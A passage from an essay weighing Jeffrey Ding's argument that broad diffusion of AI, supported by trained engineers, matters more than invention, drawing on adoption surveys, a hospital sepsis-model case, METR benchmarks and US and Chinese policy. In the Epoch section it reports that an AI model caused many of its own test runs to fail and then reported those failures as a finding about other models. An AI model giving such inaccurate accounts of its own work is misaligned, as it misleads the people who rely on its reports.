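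But the Chinese figure depends on a narrow count of workers. China had about 1.76 million industrial robots in 2023, so a density of 470 implies a manufacturing workforce of about 37 million. Chinese manufacturing employs more than 100 million people if small private firms are included. With 100 million workers, the density would be about 175, well below the American figure. China has far more industrial robots than any other country, but whether it uses them more intensively than the United States depends on which workers are counted.

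Robot density is also a poor measure of AI adoption. Many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement and use no AI, and they are concentrated in large car and electronics plants. Ding warned in 2024 against judging China by a few exceptional industries, and the warning seems to apply here.

Chinese policy may be a bigger challenge to Ding's assessment. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) cites Kyle Chan, an AI expert at the Brookings Institution, who believes that China is now concentrating on diffusion while the United States pursues breakthroughs. If Chan is right, China has adopted the strategy that Ding recommends to Washington.

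Ding had argued in 2024 that state direction would not work well for this purpose. A government can build high-speed railways from the top down, but he thinks small and medium-sized firms adopt general-purpose technologies only when the market gives them reason to. He cites the Soviet Union, which could produce inventions but lacked the market institutions to spread them quickly. If small Chinese firms adopt AI widely and productively under state encouragement, he will have been wrong about how technologies spread, though he could still be right that their spread matters more than invention.

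By 2025 interviewers were asking Ding whether China was catching up. Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* raised the possibility that China's strong technology companies and enthusiasm for open-source AI were closing the gap. Open-source models make AI cheaper to obtain, but according to Ding's theory, a firm still needs people who can adapt them to its work.

His main argument has stayed the same. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he again argued that implementation matters more than innovation. In *China vs. USA* (2026), a South China Morning Post interview, he described the contest as a "diffusion marathon" in which countries would build AI into their economies over decades.

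Ding therefore wants the United States to train AI engineers in more places and help smaller firms use the technology, and he prefers "running fast" to restricting China's access. He criticises American export controls on advanced chips for being based on the assumption that a country leads by monopolising innovations. I don't think his theory settles whether the controls are a good idea, because firms need chips to run AI as well as to develop it, so controls could slow diffusion in China too. We can't tell from the history of machine tools whether they slow it enough to justify their drawbacks.

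### How far the historical cases support the theory

Meacci's (2025) review in *International Affairs*, *Technology and the rise of great powers*, presents Ding's book as a challenge to the idea that where innovation happens decides which economy dominates. But the winners in Ding's cases were also major inventors. Britain produced a large share of the important inventions of the Industrial Revolution, and the United States pioneered much of modern computing. A country that invented little, adopted widely and became the leading economy would clearly separate the effect of adoption from that of invention, but none of Ding's three winners fits that description.

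Sorting technologies into types is also difficult. In his thesis, Ding considers cotton, iron and steam power as possible leading sectors in Britain, and iron, the steam engine and the factory system as possible general-purpose technologies. Because iron and steam are on both lists, he has to tell the two accounts apart by when and how each technology raised productivity. That leaves room for judgement, especially when the historian already knows which country came out ahead.

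Cause and effect could also run the other way, as with Britain's mills and mechanics. When a country's firms adopt a new technology, they will want more engineers, and its colleges will expand to train them.

Ding makes his argument cautiously. He concludes in his thesis that diffusion explains the three cases better than leading sectors do, but he attributes Japan's stagnation only partly to its slow spread of computing. He also considers other explanations, such as foreign threats that push governments to invest in technology. On AI, he writes of a "possible" shift in power between the United States and China. He expects any such shift to take decades, so a few years of adoption figures can't show whether he is right.

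## Does the spread of AI depend on broad engineering skill?

A shortage of skill seems to hold back some firms that want to build AI into their work. But the missing skill is often an understanding of both AI and the firm's own business, and many firms that don't use AI say they have no use for it. AI systems can now also do much of the technical work of adapting software, which weakens the case for training large numbers of engineers to do it, although the systems are worse at judging whether the result is good.

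### Adapting a model to a hospital

The three groups in the tweaker study have counterparts in hospitals' use of AI to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software to many American hospitals, built a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Epic is the closest counterpart to the inventor, although it did not invent the statistical methods.

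In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis. It raised alerts in 18 percent of stays, or about 7,000, but only about 840 of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

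A hospital in this position needs tweakers. They might find that its patients are older than those in the original data, or that its doctors order tests at a different stage. They can retrain the model on local records or change the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms, so setting it well takes someone who understands the statistics and someone who knows how many interruptions ward staff can tolerate.

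Implementers run the system and check it. Duke University's hospital built its own sepsis model and asked nurses to watch the scores and call the emergency doctors. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) found that the nurses had to work out for themselves how to discuss a score with a busy doctor when neither of them could see how the model had reached it. The nurses wrote no code, but without them the scores would have had little effect. They were also solving problems the designers had not foreseen, which made them partly tweakers.

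A hospital adopting AI today might start with a general model from a company such as OpenAI or Google. Its tweakers would spend less time retraining the model and more time connecting it to patient records, writing its instructions and testing it on past cases, and someone would still have to notice its mistakes.

Organisations sometimes adopt AI before they have enough skilled engineers. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure faster than the country can safeguard against the risks. If they are right, a lack of skill sometimes makes AI work badly rather than spread slowly.

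### Casual use and organisational change

Anyone who can type can use a chatbot, and chatbots have spread quickly without much help from engineers on the user's side. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. That growth is diffusion, but it is weak evidence about whether employers have changed how they work.

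The best evidence that the two differ comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official pay records. The workers were in eleven occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accountancy, teaching and software development. Chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, or roughly an hour a week. The study found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

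About 47 percent of workers used chatbots where their employer did not encourage it, compared with 83 percent where the employer did. This is only a correlation, since employers may encourage chatbots where they are most useful. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks by themselves, so the time savings today could be much larger.

Deeper changes can lower productivity at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) followed tens of thousands of American manufacturers between 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI tended to become less productive in the short run, and older firms struggled most. The study used statistical methods to separate the effect of AI from differences between adopters and other firms, so it is better evidence of cause than a simple comparison. The pattern resembles the slow gains from American electrification.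 But the study covers industrial AI from before the chatbot boom, and a short-run loss could reflect the cost of new equipment as much as a shortage of people who could use it.

### Do firms lack the skill to adopt AI?

Official surveys differ on this question depending on which firms they cover. The UK's Office for National Statistics reported in 2025 that 9 percent of firms had adopted AI in 2023. The most common obstacle was difficulty identifying a use for it, which 39 percent of firms mentioned, while 21 percent mentioned cost and 16 percent mentioned a lack of AI expertise.

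The US Census Bureau's survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses, suggests the same. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) found that firms in the survey without AI mostly said it did not apply to their business. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks about obstacles only at firms that have considered using AI and decided against it. Those firms most often cite a lack of relevant expertise.

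These results are compatible, because a firm has to see a use for AI before it can discover that it lacks the people to install it. Lack of skill may therefore become a more common complaint as interest grows. Some firms may also see no use for AI because nobody on the staff knows enough to spot one. The survey can't show whether a small builder who says that AI is irrelevant is right. The answers are also managers' opinions about what is stopping them, so they do not show that hiring an engineer would have led a firm to adopt AI.

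Studies of firms' staff find a clearer link with skill. In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina and colleagues (2023) used workers' CVs and job advertisements from American firms. They found that firms that started with more highly educated workers, and more workers trained in science and engineering, later invested more in AI. Because these differences in staff came before the investment, the investment is less likely to have caused them, but rich and well-run firms may both hire more graduates and buy more technology. The study also measures AI investment by counting workers with AI skills, so it would largely miss a firm that bought a finished product and installed it without specialist staff.

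Tambe (2025) found in *Reskilling the Workforce for AI* that employers wanted AI-related skills across many occupations outside the IT department, and that AI investments were associated with higher stock-market values at firms where subject experts had such skills. This is a correlation too, but it fits the hospital case. A radiologist who knows some statistics can see that a model is failing on a certain kind of scan, while a programmer might not know where to look.

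A field experiment in Kenya gives better evidence of cause, though for a different kind of skill. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 small-business owners to receive either an AI adviser on WhatsApp or an ordinary business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to business performance. Owners who were already doing well gained around 15 to 20 percent, while those who were doing badly lost around 8 to 10 percent. The struggling owners asked about harder problems, which may be why the advice hurt them.

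The adviser probably caused these gains and losses, because the researchers assigned it at random. But business ability was not randomly assigned, so something else about the successful owners, such as having more money to invest, could explain why they benefited. The experiment supports the idea that people need competence to get value from AI, but none of the owners needed to be an engineer, and the competence they did need included knowing their own trade.

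This evidence makes it plausible that skill limits the more ambitious uses of AI, but it is much weaker support for the claim that a country would adopt AI faster if it trained more engineers. Establishing the second claim would require something like comparing similar regions after one of them opened new engineering courses for reasons unrelated to local demand.

### Can AI do the tweaking?

All of these studies assume that people adapt new technology to its uses. A steam engine could not help with that work, but a hospital can ask an AI agent to write the software that connects a model to the hospital's records, test the connection and fix the errors. If agents can do this well, the supply of human engineers could matter much less than it did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

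AI's software skills are improving fast. METR, an independent evaluator of AI, measures them with a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, or growing about eightfold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with tasks that take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Much of the progress in coding has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success and is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer.

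The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong.

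Some direct evidence suggests that agents can install systems as well as write code. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra can install and test software by itself and troubleshoot problems that appear on the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, it scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task. The technology newsletter Latent Space, which had early access, tried the model on every practical task its staff could think of and concluded that it was a fully capable AI engineer. OpenAI's description and the expert testing do not show how agents perform in an ordinary firm with old software and badly kept records, but it would be surprising if none of this ability carried over.

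The work is also becoming cheap. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell fastest soon after a model first reached a given score. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

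When AI gets cheaper, the cost of the whole job falls by a smaller proportion. Suppose a firm spends $1,000 on AI to adapt a system and $1,000 on a person to check it. If the AI's price falls 13-fold while checking costs the same, the total falls from $2,000 to about $1,077, a saving of less than half. Nearly all of the remaining cost is checking, so further price cuts save little until AI can do the checking too.

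### What agents still get wrong

METR's time-horizon measure leaves out much of what a tweaker knows. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares METR's human times with those of a new hire or freelancer who has little background on the project. An experienced employee would often be quicker because they have learned things on the job that nobody wrote down. An AI agent can read every manual without learning, for example, that the night shift enters its readings an hour late. This kind of knowledge is similar to the tacit knowledge that British apprentices gained in the workshop.

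In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that forecasters exaggerate what models can do in real work. Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times those that OpenAI's models managed inside the company, and 41 times those that Google's models managed. Naam disputes these extrapolations, and the results do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. They do suggest that success in a tidy test overstates how much of a messy job an agent can take over.

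In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged how well AI models did the work of Epoch AI's own staff, using the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement, and the output for every task would have needed revision.

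One of the mistakes was the kind a good tweaker would catch. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures, which it had caused, as an important finding about the models. In a hospital, an agent that made a similar mistake might conclude that a sepsis model was useless when the fault was in the connection to the laboratory.

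Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try. Newer models still fall short on other tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard for employees. Epoch is a small research organisation grading its own kind of work, so the percentages would not apply to a factory, but the failures on open-ended tasks match what others have found. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

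Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects are felt. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Someone therefore has to work out how to make testing faster.

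This is a good reply to the claim that AI agents will soon remove every obstacle to adoption, but it also weakens the case for solving the problem by training engineers. More engineers would not shorten a clinical trial if the delay came from the rules, and at Duke the hard part was getting nurses and doctors to work together in a new way. Managers, regulators and subject experts may be scarcer than people who can write software.

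Some of the work that remains is physical or involves dealing with people. Mollick (2026) judges in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models are almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that most jobs also include many other tasks. Still, agents can reduce the number of engineers a firm needs without doing a whole job. If one engineer with several agents can do what used to take a team, a country could adapt AI to its industries with far fewer specialists, provided they were good enough to catch the agents' mistakes. The skilled elite in the tweaker study would then be a better guide to AI adoption than Ding's broad base of engineers.

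### Mokyr's view of AI

Since winning the Nobel prize in October 2025, Mokyr has been more relaxed about AI than many economists. At the press conference after the award, he played down fears that it would cause mass unemployment. Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2026), a podcast episode, presents him as less worried about AI than about the social and political institutions around it. That view is fairly close to that of Kapoor and colleagues, who also focus on institutions. It isn't an endorsement of Ding's policy of training more engineers, which would be surprising from Mokyr because he refuses to predict AI's effects.

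### Chinese and American policy

China's main policy on adoption is "AI Plus", which its State Council, the national cabinet, issued in August 2025. It aims for more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, in fields from manufacturing to health care and government. It calls for AI education at every level of schooling and more advanced training for top talent. It also calls for national centres where developers can test AI applications before industry adopts them. Such testing is closer to the tweakers' work than a general course would be.

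The targets could encourage local officials to give out subscriptions to AI agents instead of helping factories reorganise around AI. Subscriptions raise the share of firms that use an agent, though the firms may do little with them. Reorganising a factory takes longer and is much harder to count.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its worker-training proposals are mainly for the wider workforce. They would add AI skills to existing education and training programmes, and clarify the tax rules so that employers could pay for AI training without adding to their workers' taxable income. The plan also proposes more apprenticeships for the jobs needed to build and maintain data centres, such as electricians and heating and cooling technicians.

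These technicians are implementers in the old sense, and a shortage of them could delay the supply of computing power. But they don't adapt AI to a particular hospital or factory, and a short course in using chatbots will not prepare a nurse or a production manager to do that either. The plan gives less attention to subject experts who know enough about AI to test and change a system than it gives to technicians or people taking short courses.
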